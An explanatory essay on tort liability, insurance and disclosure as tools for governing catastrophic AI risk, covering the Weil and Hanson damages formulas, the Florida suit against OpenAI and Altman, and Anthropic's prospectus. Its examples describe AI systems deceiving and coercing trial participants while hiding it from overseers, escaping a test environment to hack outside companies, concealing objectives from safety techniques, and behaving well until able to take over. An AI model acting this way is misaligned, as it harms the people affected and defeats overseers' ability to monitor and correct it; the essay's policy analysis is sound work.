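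Some harms fall outside the reach of liability, however large they are. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes a scenario in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. The victims could sue OpenAI, but they could not plausibly sue Meta for speeding up the race.

### Weil's charge for near misses

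Nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, so Weil wants courts to award them earlier. If an AI system does a small amount of harm that could easily have been much worse, he would make the company pay punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, for the larger risk it took.

Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough willing participants, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

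A court would reach such an award in four steps:

1. It decides which disasters are too large to insure. Weil told AXRP that he would start with a low threshold and raise it for companies that can insure more. If a company had a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would cover disasters up to that size, and only larger ones would count towards the punitive award.
2. It estimates the risk of those larger disasters as a reasonable person with the company's information would have seen it at the time. Experts could multiply the chance that a model was able to cause a particular disaster by the chance that it would do so if able. If these were 10% and 2%, the risk would be 0.2%. Adding up the known routes to disaster gives a minimum, because the experts will miss some.
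3. It asks how far the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have prevented the large one.
4. It divides the total among the victims.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives this formula for one victim's share:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

Here *N* is the expected harm from uninsurable disasters, *C*ₚ is the victim's compensatory damages, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. *E*ₚ is an elasticity, which measures how closely the catastrophic risk is tied to this victim's injury. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by 10%. *E*ₐ is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

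Suppose the system also gave another hundred patients the wrong dose because of a clerical error, which did as much harm but had little to do with deception.

| Victims | Compensatory damages each | Elasticity | Punitive damages each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deceived patients | $100,000 | 1 | $16.7 million |
| 100 patients given the wrong dose | $100,000 | 0.2 | $3.3 million |

The punitive damages still come to $2 billion. Fixing only the clerical fault would have saved the company $10 million in compensation but nothing in punitive damages. To reduce those, it would have had to make the catastrophe less likely.

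The formula is ambiguous about near misses that might never have happened. If the deception had only a 50% chance of occurring, a company facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $1 billion, half of the harm it risked. The formula corrects for this if *C*ₜ is the harm the company should have expected beforehand. That would be $5 million rather than $10 million, and the award would double to $4 billion. But Weil suggests measuring *C*ₜ by the harm the system actually did, which gives the $2 billion in his example.

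### Hanson's simpler formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar scheme in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI system improving itself so fast that nobody can stop it. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and he wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. He expects many near misses for every such disaster, for example when an AI system tries to hide its plans but fails. He would apply strict liability, require insurance, and set damages at

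*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*,

where *H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose *M*, which must be above 0, and *F*, which must be above 1. In this formula, *N* is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
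- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

The clinical trial meets at least two conditions, since the system acted as an agent and deceived people. Negligent monitoring might be a third. With *M* at $1 million and *H* at $10 million, the damages would be:

| Conditions met | *F* = 2 | *F* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $44 million | $275 million |
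| 3 | $88 million | $1.4 billion |
| 8 | $2.8 billion | $4.3 trillion |

A dispute over a single condition in Hanson's formula can multiply the award by five, even though the formula looks more mechanical than Weil's. Weil told AXRP that some of the conditions are matters of degree and that he sees no good reason to weigh them all equally. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, whereas Weil would rather they try to estimate the actual risk, even if they do it badly. Daniel Filan, the host, suggested writing a simple formula that approximates Weil's. Weil liked the idea and said a legislature could require juries to use it, but he thought nobody yet knew enough to write one.

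Either scheme could make victims very rich. In Weil's example, someone with a $100,000 injury would receive $20.1 million, which might tempt people to seek out such injuries. Hanson later added that much of the money should go to a wider group than the victims. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses sending part of it to an AI safety fund.

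### Objections and replies

If an AI system behaves perfectly until it can take over, there will be no near miss for a court to punish. Weil admits in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for disasters that come without warning. But he thinks one likely near miss per system would be enough, because companies respond to the damages they expect. His examples are a failed takeover attempt and a system with such narrow goals that it has no reason to avoid being caught. The hacking incidents of 2026 support him, since AI agents from more than one company broke into outside systems without causing a catastrophe. But more capable systems may be better at hiding what they do.

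A company could also reduce the risk of small incidents but not the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose its system has a 50% chance of causing a $10 million near miss and a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. For $50 million, the company can cut the chance of the near miss to 5%, but the chance of the catastrophe stays the same. Whether this saves the company money depends on which version of Weil's formula the court uses.

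| Size of the punitive award | Expected damages before | Expected damages after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $2 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.1 billion | about $900 million |
| $2 billion divided by the chance of a near miss | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $4.5 million |

If the award is fixed, a company can profit greatly by preventing near misses without reducing the underlying risk. If the award grows as near misses become rarer, the company gains almost nothing by doing this. But the court would then have to award $40 billion over injuries worth $10 million, and it still could not punish a company that had eliminated near misses altogether. Weil told AXRP that he worries about companies gaming the rule in this way. Weighting awards by elasticity applies the damages to the right cases, but it does not stop a company from preventing only those cases.

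Juries might struggle with such small probabilities. A jury that put the risk at 2% instead of 0.2% would award $20 billion instead of $2 billion. Weil expects each side to call experts, and he thinks mistakes matter little if they average out. He adds that a regulator would have to make much the same estimate before seeing how the system fails.

The mistakes may not average out. Reid Hastie and W. Kip Viscusi argued that juries are likely to set punitive damages badly, largely because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. Lempert disputes their case in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*. Weil's proposal would be especially awkward for jurors, who could use the accident to work out which dangers the company should have considered but would have to estimate the odds as if they didn't know it had happened. Hindsight could also make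 jurors too lenient, because they would know that the catastrophe didn't happen.

The legal obstacles are larger. Calandrillo (2012) explains that the US Supreme Court has increasingly presumed that punitive awards above ten times the actual damages are unconstitutional. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the actual damages. If a court cut it to ten times, the company would pay $100 million in punitive damages, or 5% of what Weil thinks it should.

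Courts also normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Calandrillo sees no economic justification for this rule when a defendant has escaped liability on other occasions. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a related argument decades ago. Weil admits that courts did not follow it, and he doesn't expect them to follow him either. A legislature could drop the requirement, and Weil thinks a clear statute might also ease the Supreme Court's concern that companies should have fair warning.

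Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the proposal would work well even if it were legal. He thinks small harms that reliably accompany large risks may be hard to find, and that juries' estimates would vary widely. A company might then decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

Dean Ball objects to leaving these questions to the courts at all. He points out that judges, juries and legal scholars built most of modern strict liability without anyone voting for it, and he fears they could extend it to AI in ways that stifle innovation. He suggests that developers and their customers agree in advance who will pay for what, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the contracts, in return for protection from lawsuits. Such contracts could include payments to outsiders, but they would have no part in the negotiations.

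Weil partly agrees, since he would also prefer legislation. A legislature can announce the rules before the first accident, without having to wait for a case as a court does. He and Ball still disagree about how much liability those rules should impose. Ball accepts that his contracts would not deal with catastrophes, but he doubts that liability alone would do much to prevent them, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses.

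### Compulsory insurance

An insurance premium is harder for a manager to ignore than a lawsuit that may never come. Weil wants the law to require more insurance for more dangerous models. A developer could release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it at an affordable price, or persuaded investors to set aside enough money. This is his answer to Filan's worry about leaders who dismiss the danger, since they would still have to convince someone more cautious.

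The developer in the earlier example has a model with a 2% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, but it thinks the chance is only 0.2%. It refused to spend $300 million on a precaution that would eliminate the risk. In the next table, a hypothetical insurer knows the true odds, charges the developer exactly the loss it expects, and drops the charge if the developer takes the precaution.

| Required cover | Premium | Uninsured loss the company expects | Saving from the precaution | Does the company take it? |
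|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $80 million | $280 million | No |
| $20 billion | $400 million | $60 million | $460 million | Yes |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion | Yes |

With $20 billion of cover, the company takes the precaution even though its leader still thinks the insurer is wrong.

It might not be able to buy that much. Weil told AXRP that the largest insurance policies are around $10 billion. Trout more recently estimated that the best-insured companies in any industry have at most $20 billion, spread over several policies. AI developers can get much less. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had perhaps $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though the figure was in dispute. At the odds in the example, the premium for that cover would be only $6 million.

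PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives limits of $2 million to $50 million for policies that cover only AI liability. According to EconoFact, insurers lack reliable data on large AI losses. S&P Global reported in February 2026 that some insurers had asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI claims. Anthropic has disclosed that insurers may be unable to provide as much coverage as it needs. A LessWrong response to Hanson, also called *foom liability*, would require leading laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, which no insurer seems ready to cover.

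Trout thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If every AI company had to carry $100 million of cover for a long list of harms, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The largest developers would insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent and has little reason to question the parent's judgement.

He would instead require only frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and he would ban pure captives. Based on his conversations with insurers, he expects few to offer much more than $500 million. The developers would therefore have to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers control. If they refused, the government could make insurers pool their money and provide the cover.

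Trout's plan depends less on frightening Altman or Musk with a large sum than on giving an insurer the power to inspect their companies and refuse them cover. It is therefore consistent with his doubt that $20 billion in reserves would change how either man behaves. If the law forbids uninsured releases, even a leader who doesn't care about $2 billion has to satisfy the inspectors.

Insurance can also make a company less careful because somebody else will pay for the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout cites cases in which insurers helped customers hide damaging information. Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might prefer low safety standards, since courts judge a company partly by what the rest of its industry does. Trout therefore thinks insurance works best with strict liability. His employer could gain from more AI insurance, though his preferred plan would give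 most of the business to a mutual insurer or an insurance pool.

### Lenders, shareholders and directors

Lenders to an AI company have more reason to fear a lawsuit than shareholders do. Suppose a bank lends a developer $10 billion at 8% interest, and each year there is a 2% chance of a damages award that wipes out the loan. The bank earns $800 million a year in interest but loses an average of $200 million a year to that risk. The same risk would matter little to a shareholder whose stake might triple. The bank therefore has more reason to demand safeguards before it lends, unless it expects the government to rescue the company. Trout thinks such a rescue is becoming more plausible as politicians come to see AI as vital to the economy and national security.

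Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so they too can ignore any damage from a disaster that the company couldn't pay for. Some may still be more cautious than the founder. A pension fund with shares in hundreds of companies would lose far more from a $16 trillion pandemic than its stake in one AI developer is worth. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims that insurers won't cover, which would give those investors a direct reason to ask about accidents. It is unclear how much influence they would have. Trout can't say whether OpenAI's backers would respond to a huge award by investing more or trying to withdraw their money.

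Directors can go further and remove the chief executive. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, warned one utility's managers about safety, but they did not listen. The institute then took its warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An AI company's board might do the same if an insurer or inspector told it directly about warnings the leader had ignored, provided the founder doesn't control the board.

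### Making rivals pay for one another

Friedman also wants AI companies to watch each other. If a company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

Suppose a disaster costs $1 trillion and the company responsible can pay only $500 billion. A rival liable for 30% of the unpaid $500 billion would owe $150 billion. If the rival saw a 1% chance of such a disaster, its expected cost would be $1.5 billion, and halving that chance would save it an expected $750 million. To reduce the risk, it could share its safety tools, press for outside audits or join the other companies in a mutual insurer. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that companies could cooperate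 like this.

Sharing the cost could make each company less careful about its own models. Friedman's simplest solution is to make the other companies pay only after the one responsible has run out of money. He notes that this could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous rival buy its technology, so he also considers starting the shared payments earlier and treating them as loans. His measure of riskiness may be a bigger problem, since a careful company with a large model could owe more than a reckless company with a small one.

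The American nuclear industry has had a similar system since 1975. If an accident costs more than one operator's insurance covers, the operators of all the large reactors share the excess, but they pay only after the accident happens. Trout points out that the operators did not create a mutual insurer or police one another effectively until after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when public anger threatened all of them and they began paying premiums in advance. This is only one industry, but it suggests that the remote prospect of a large bill may not be enough to make rivals watch each other. Friedman's scheme would probably work better with a yearly contribution that rose when any member took more risk.

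### What this means for liability caps

AI companies may ask for the kind of liability cap that nuclear operators have. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a nuclear plant buys a first layer of $500 million in private insurance for each site. The law requires large reactors to carry the maximum amount available from private sources, according to the text on OpenJurist.

If an accident costs more than the first layer covers, every large reactor contributes up to about $158 million, plus a possible surcharge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* puts the total available at more than $16 billion. Each reactor pays no more than $24.7 million a year, or about $2.3 billion for all 95, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Above the limit, Congress would decide whether to compensate victims and where to find the money. No accident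 has exceeded the first layer, so the rest of the system is untested.

If the prospect of enormous damages doesn't change anyone's behavior, as the irrelevance argument implies, capping those damages would barely weaken deterrence. A cap would still leave victims without compensation, but it could be a good trade if developers accepted compulsory insurance and inspections in return.

The level of the cap matters much more for a leader whom damages can influence. The developer in the earlier example has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would cost it $500 billion, the most it could pay. A $3 billion safety programme would halve that chance. Apart from the damages it might avoid, the programme is worth $1 billion to the developer's leader because it makes the catastrophe he personally fears less likely.

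| Cap | Expected damages | Damages saved by the programme | Total value of the programme | Does he pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | $320 million | $160 million | $1.16 billion | No |
| $200 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | Breaks even |
| None | $10 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | Yes |

A much lower cap can still make a precaution worth buying if an insurer prices the risk. In the insurance example, the precaution costs $300 million. If the law capped liability at $16 billion and required insurance for all of it, the company would have no uninsured loss, but its premium would be $320 million, just enough to justify the precaution. With a $10 billion cap, the premium would be $200 million, and the company would skip the precaution. None of these caps would reduce liability for a $10 billion hacking incident.

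Trout's 2024 proposal follows the nuclear liability model. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. He argues that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above them would reduce deterrence only a little. He also thinks a cap much above $200 billion would probably just reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. Someone who thinks the race is too fast would see that reduction as a benefit.

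His first argument also depends on the cap keeping up with the companies' valuations. A $200 billion cap would have been far above Anthropic's value in mid-2025, but it is a tenth of the valuation the company was seeking in September 2026. Regulators adjust the nuclear figures for inflation every five years, which would be much too slow for AI.

Weil rejects the nuclear model of capped liability for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can rely on rules to prevent accidents whose damage would exceed the cap. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the international Paris Convention arranges nuclear cover in layers of at least €700 million from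 private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from states jointly. It warns that a similar scheme for AI could lead to disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

A government could also cap what a company pays after a disaster and charge it beforehand for the remaining risk. Trout proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on the chance and cost of disasters too large to insure. If the chance was 0.1% and the damage $5 trillion, the fee would be $5 billion. For extinction, the fee would be only a tax on risk, since nobody would be left to claim compensation. He would use the money to support safety research.

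The United States once charged nuclear operators for government cover, with a fee based only on a plant's maximum power. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. Trout would instead set AI developers' fees by surveying experts, including the developers, about the risks of different kinds of model. Each expert would give an estimate and predict the others' answers, and would earn more for an answer that proved more common than the group had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy as long as most of the others are honest. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout would make sure that most of the experts had no stake in the result, and might leave out a company's own answer when setting its fee. A company whose chief executive put the risk at zero would still have to pay a fee based on other people's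 estimates before it could start training.

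## How legal exposure changes what leaders say

A chief executive who says that AI could kill everyone takes a legal risk, because anyone his products later injure can quote him in court. American courts let plaintiffs use a defendant's own words against him, even from an old podcast interview, although they usually exclude other out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert (hearsay). If heavier liability makes such remarks riskier, leaders may stop making them, and outsiders will know less about what they believe.

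### What a warning can prove

In a negligence case, a warning helps to show that the harm was foreseeable. Courts ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so a leader can't avoid liability just by testifying that he never thought of the danger. A plaintiff might also quote one company's leader against another company. When Amodei tells the public that AI agents may soon be able to take over the internet, he makes it harder for Meta to argue later that nobody foresaw the danger.

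Punitive damages usually depend more on what the defendant knew. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". Malice includes despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. Florida requires intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, the lives and safety of the people exposed to it.

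Florida also allows higher punitive damages in some cases where a company's leader knew of the danger. Punitive damages there usually can't exceed three times the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater. The limit rises to four times, or $2 million, if the only motive was unreasonable financial gain and a senior decision-maker actually knew that the conduct was unreasonably dangerous and very likely to injure someone. For a victim with $10 million in compensatory damages, proving this would raise the limit from $30 million to $40 million. A leader who never admits to knowing about a danger can therefore protect his company from some punitive damages, though not from compensatory damages.

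The best-known product case of this kind is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, which a California appeals court decided in 1981. A Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, another car hit it from behind, and it caught fire. The driver died and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision at about 20 miles an hour. There was evidence that changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles an hour. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld the lower amount, citing evidence that Ford's managers knew about the danger and put off fixing it to save money.

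### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

Florida is now trying to use an AI leader's warnings in a similar way. On 1 June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in the state court for Highlands County. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes ten claims. Four rely on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the rest are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Altman is personally a defendant to every claim except fraudulent misrepresentation. He would have to pay any judgment against him himself, unless OpenAI or an insurer paid it.

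Most of the allegations concern harms far smaller than extinction. The state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, advised the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025, made teenagers dependent on it, and collected children's data without their parents' consent. The state is seeking damages, an injunction, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful under the trade practices law if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive.

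Florida quotes Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and his blog post from that year saying a superhuman system might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. It also quotes his remark that he keeps guns, gold and gas masks. In its defective-design claim, the state alleges that he and OpenAI know ChatGPT could cause harm, including "the extinction of humanity", and "chose to release their product anyway". One test for a defective design is whether a product's dangers outweigh its benefits, and Florida argues that these dangers outweigh any benefit of ChatGPT.

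Florida's complaint stretches Altman's 2015 remarks, which were about AI in general and superhuman systems in particular. The state is suing over a chatbot that came out seven years later. Its lawyers may have seen this weakness, because in the next paragraph they turn to the "more immediate" dangers of violence, self-harm and addiction.

The state's main example of gross negligence is the release of GPT-4o. It alleges that Altman pushed the model out without enough safety review and that OpenAI ignored precautions its own scientists had urged. The state uses almost the exact words of Florida's definition of gross negligence. It reserves the right to seek punitive damages and already lists them among its requested remedies, but Florida doesn't let a plaintiff claim them until it has shown a reasonable basis for them in the evidence.

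The case spent part of the summer in federal court, but a judge had sent it back to state court by mid-September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The court seems not to have ruled on this request by early December. Florida was already conducting a criminal investigation when it sued. It had opened the investigation after prosecutors read the Florida State gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced.

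By the time Florida requested the injunction, Altman had endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and the state used this against him too. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state's lawyers wrote that OpenAI and Altman had publicly endorsed the injunction and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier said that Altman could join the request if he meant what he had said. But Altman had supported a slower pace for the whole industry, and this injunction would bind only OpenAI, so he could oppose it without contradicting himself.

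The subscribers in the antitrust suit cite the leaders' support for slowing down as evidence of an illegal agreement, and Florida cites it as a reason to make OpenAI slow down. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a chief executive to say less about the subject.

### Whether a p(doom) shows knowledge of a defect

A leader's general estimate of the odds of doom probably wouldn't prove that they knew about a specific defect. Ford's managers had test results for the fuel tank that later burned, but someone who gives a 25% chance that AI goes very badly hasn't said whether a particular chatbot will help a gunman. A judge might also exclude a prediction of human extinction as much more likely to prejudice a jury than to inform it.

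A statement helps a plaintiff more when it describes the kind of harm that happened. The table compares four statements as evidence in two kinds of case. Florida cites the first three.

| Statement | If a chatbot advises a gunman | If AI agents hack another company |
|---|---|---|
| Altman in 2015: AI will probably end the world | Very weak | Weak |
| Altman in 2023: an AI that could "hack into computer systems" is a reason to be nervous | Irrelevant | Shows that he foresaw this kind of harm |
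| OpenAI in 2023: GPT-4 may give advice on committing crimes | Strong | Weak |
| OpenAI in July 2026: its agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies | Irrelevant | Strong evidence in any later case |

The 2023 statement about GPT-4, from a technical report, is much less dramatic than talk of extinction. But it is much closer to Ford's crash tests, because two years before the shooting, OpenAI was describing the kind of behaviour that Florida complains about.

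A leader's p(doom) could still influence how a jury judges the company's precautions. Florida and Adam Raine's estate both allege that OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o. Rushed testing would look careless at any company, but especially at one whose chief executive has said that the technology could kill everyone, because he could hardly argue that more testing would have been excessive.

As AI systems act more independently, the leaders' warnings may also more closely match the harms that people sue over. If a swarm of Anthropic's agents took over the internet next spring, a plaintiff could quote Amodei's September essay to show that he had warned of both the kind of disaster and its timing.

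### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that fears lawsuits from injured people has reason to keep quiet about danger, but securities law requires it to describe the danger to investors. Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June, the day Florida sued OpenAI, and made a version public on 26 October. In the key sentence, which gives no probability, the company writes that concerns "have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders, and that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence.

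Other passages would be more useful to someone suing Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. Anthropic also warns that Claude does so much of the company's coding and research, including safety research, that a misaligned model could introduce flaws into future ones.

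The company adds that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover. It is therefore telling investors that it could bear much of the cost itself.

Nolan counts about 94 pages on risk in Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing, ABC News says about 90, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) says nearly 100. This is very long, given that the SEC requires a summary when the section exceeds 15 pages. But the length is a poor measure of how much Anthropic fears extinction, because many of the pages cover ordinary business problems such as slower revenue growth, new regulation and the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

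A prospectus is ambiguous evidence of what a company believes, but the law gives the company a strong reason to be honest in it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over an important false statement or misleading omission in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the officers who sign it may also have to pay, unless they investigated with reasonable care.

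But the same law gives a company reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of, because investors will find it hard to sue over a risk it disclosed. Courts may also dismiss a claim about an optimistic forecast if the company included specific warnings with it. A company terrified of AI and an unworried one with careful lawyers could therefore print the same sentence about existential risk. That sentence would be better evidence of fear if companies whose leaders dismiss the danger left it out of their filings.

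Anthropic also avoids giving an opinion that investors could challenge, because it writes only that people have raised concerns. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an opinion in such a filing if the company didn't hold it, or if the company left out facts and this made the opinion misleading. If Anthropic had written that it thought a catastrophe unlikely, investors could have compared this with Amodei's 25%.

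Statements about the past are easier to interpret. ABC News reports that Anthropic admits its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on that ground. Anthropic had little to gain from writing "have been" if no one had circumvented its safeguards.

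Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". He points out that its filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

Hubinger's September post supports this reading. An investor who read only the sentence about existential risk wouldn't learn how worried the head of the company's alignment research was. The criticism is less convincing for the passages about models that conceal their aims, because those passages are alarming by the standards of an ordinary company.

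### Why silence becomes harder to interpret

Suppose a company sees a 5% chance that one of its agents will seriously harm outsiders. If that happened, the chance of a jury awarding $2 billion in punitive damages would be 10%, or 30% if the chief executive had publicly warned about the danger. His warnings therefore add 5% × 20% × $2 billion, or $20 million, to the company's expected damages. If a new law tripled the award, they would add $60 million. A chief executive who thought speaking out was worth $40 million to the company, perhaps because it attracts researchers, would do so under the old law and keep quiet under the new one, even if his beliefs stayed the same.

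Weil's proposal for near misses could make it especially expensive for a chief executive to state a p(doom), because jurors would have that figure as a starting point when they estimated the risk. It would usually be the wrong figure, since it covers the whole industry, but defence lawyers would prefer not to have to explain that to a jury.

Outsiders could then infer much less from a leader's silence. In the next table, half of all leaders are frightened and half are not, and heavier liability discourages both groups from giving warnings. The percentages in the first two rows are invented.

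| | Light liability | Heavy liability |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened leaders who warn the public | 60% | 15% |
| Unworried leaders who warn the public | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that a leader who warns is frightened | 75% | 94% |
| Chance that a silent leader is frightened | 33% | 46% |

Under heavy liability, a leader's warning of catastrophe is better evidence that he is afraid, because warnings are legally risky and leaders who only wanted publicity have mostly stopped giving them. But only 8% of leaders still give one, compared with 40% under light liability, and the other 92% are almost as likely to be frightened as not. Someone who guessed a leader's beliefs from whether he gave a warning would be right 70% of the time under light liability and 57% under heavy liability.

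There is no clear evidence yet that lawsuits have silenced any AI leader. Altman refused to give even a range for the odds of catastrophe on 30 July, two months after Florida quoted his old warnings against him, but he had been toning down his warnings since 2023. Amodei became more outspoken in September while his company was preparing to sell shares.

The effect may be stronger inside companies, where frank warnings matter more. After General Motors delayed a recall over faulty ignition switches, US regulators released a 2008 presentation in which the company told employees which words to avoid when writing about safety problems. The list included "defect", "catastrophic" and "apocalyptic". An AI researcher who learned to avoid such words would leave less evidence for plaintiffs, but colleagues would find it harder to tell which problems were urgent.

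Liability can encourage some kinds of warning too. Florida is suing OpenAI for failing to warn users and for assuring them that ChatGPT was safe. A company can better defend itself against such claims if it has clearly warned users about the particular danger. A chief executive's p(doom) doesn't help, because parents can't learn from it what a chatbot might say to their child. Heavier liability might therefore lead to fewer predictions about humanity and more warnings about specific product dangers. Users would benefit, but the public would learn less about how leaders see the larger danger.

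### Ways to keep leaders candid

A government could require every developer to publish its estimates of the same risks, so that honest companies wouldn't be the only ones providing evidence against themselves. California's 2025 law on frontier AI partly does this by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, a much clearer definition than "doom" has. It also bans misleading statements about such risks, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

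California doesn't ask AI companies for their odds of catastrophe. If it did, outsiders could compare companies, but each company would have a reason to give low figures. Company lawyers might also list every danger, as in a prospectus, without making clear which ones worry the company. Outside evaluators with access to the models would have to check the estimates.

Courts could also limit how plaintiffs use general warnings. They already refuse to treat a repair after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because that could discourage repairs. A legislature could protect broad forecasts about AI in the same way but let plaintiffs use test results and internal reports about a particular model. Florida could then no longer use Altman's 2015 remarks, which prove little, but could still use the GPT-4 report and the evidence about GPT-4o's testing. It would be hard to stop companies from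 disguising a known defect as a broad forecast.

AI companies might disclose more near misses if they had a reporting system like aviation's. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. But Weil wants victims to sue over near misses, and confidential reports would make that harder unless victims could get the same facts from other evidence.

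Whistleblower protection relies on employees instead of leaders to disclose risks. California forbids large developers to punish staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, so an employee who could show that leaders privately believed the risks were much worse than they told investors might have a financial reason to come forward. Such an employee could provide information like Coxon's claim that his bosses express more fear in private. But leaders who expect leaks can become as guarded in meetings as they are in public.
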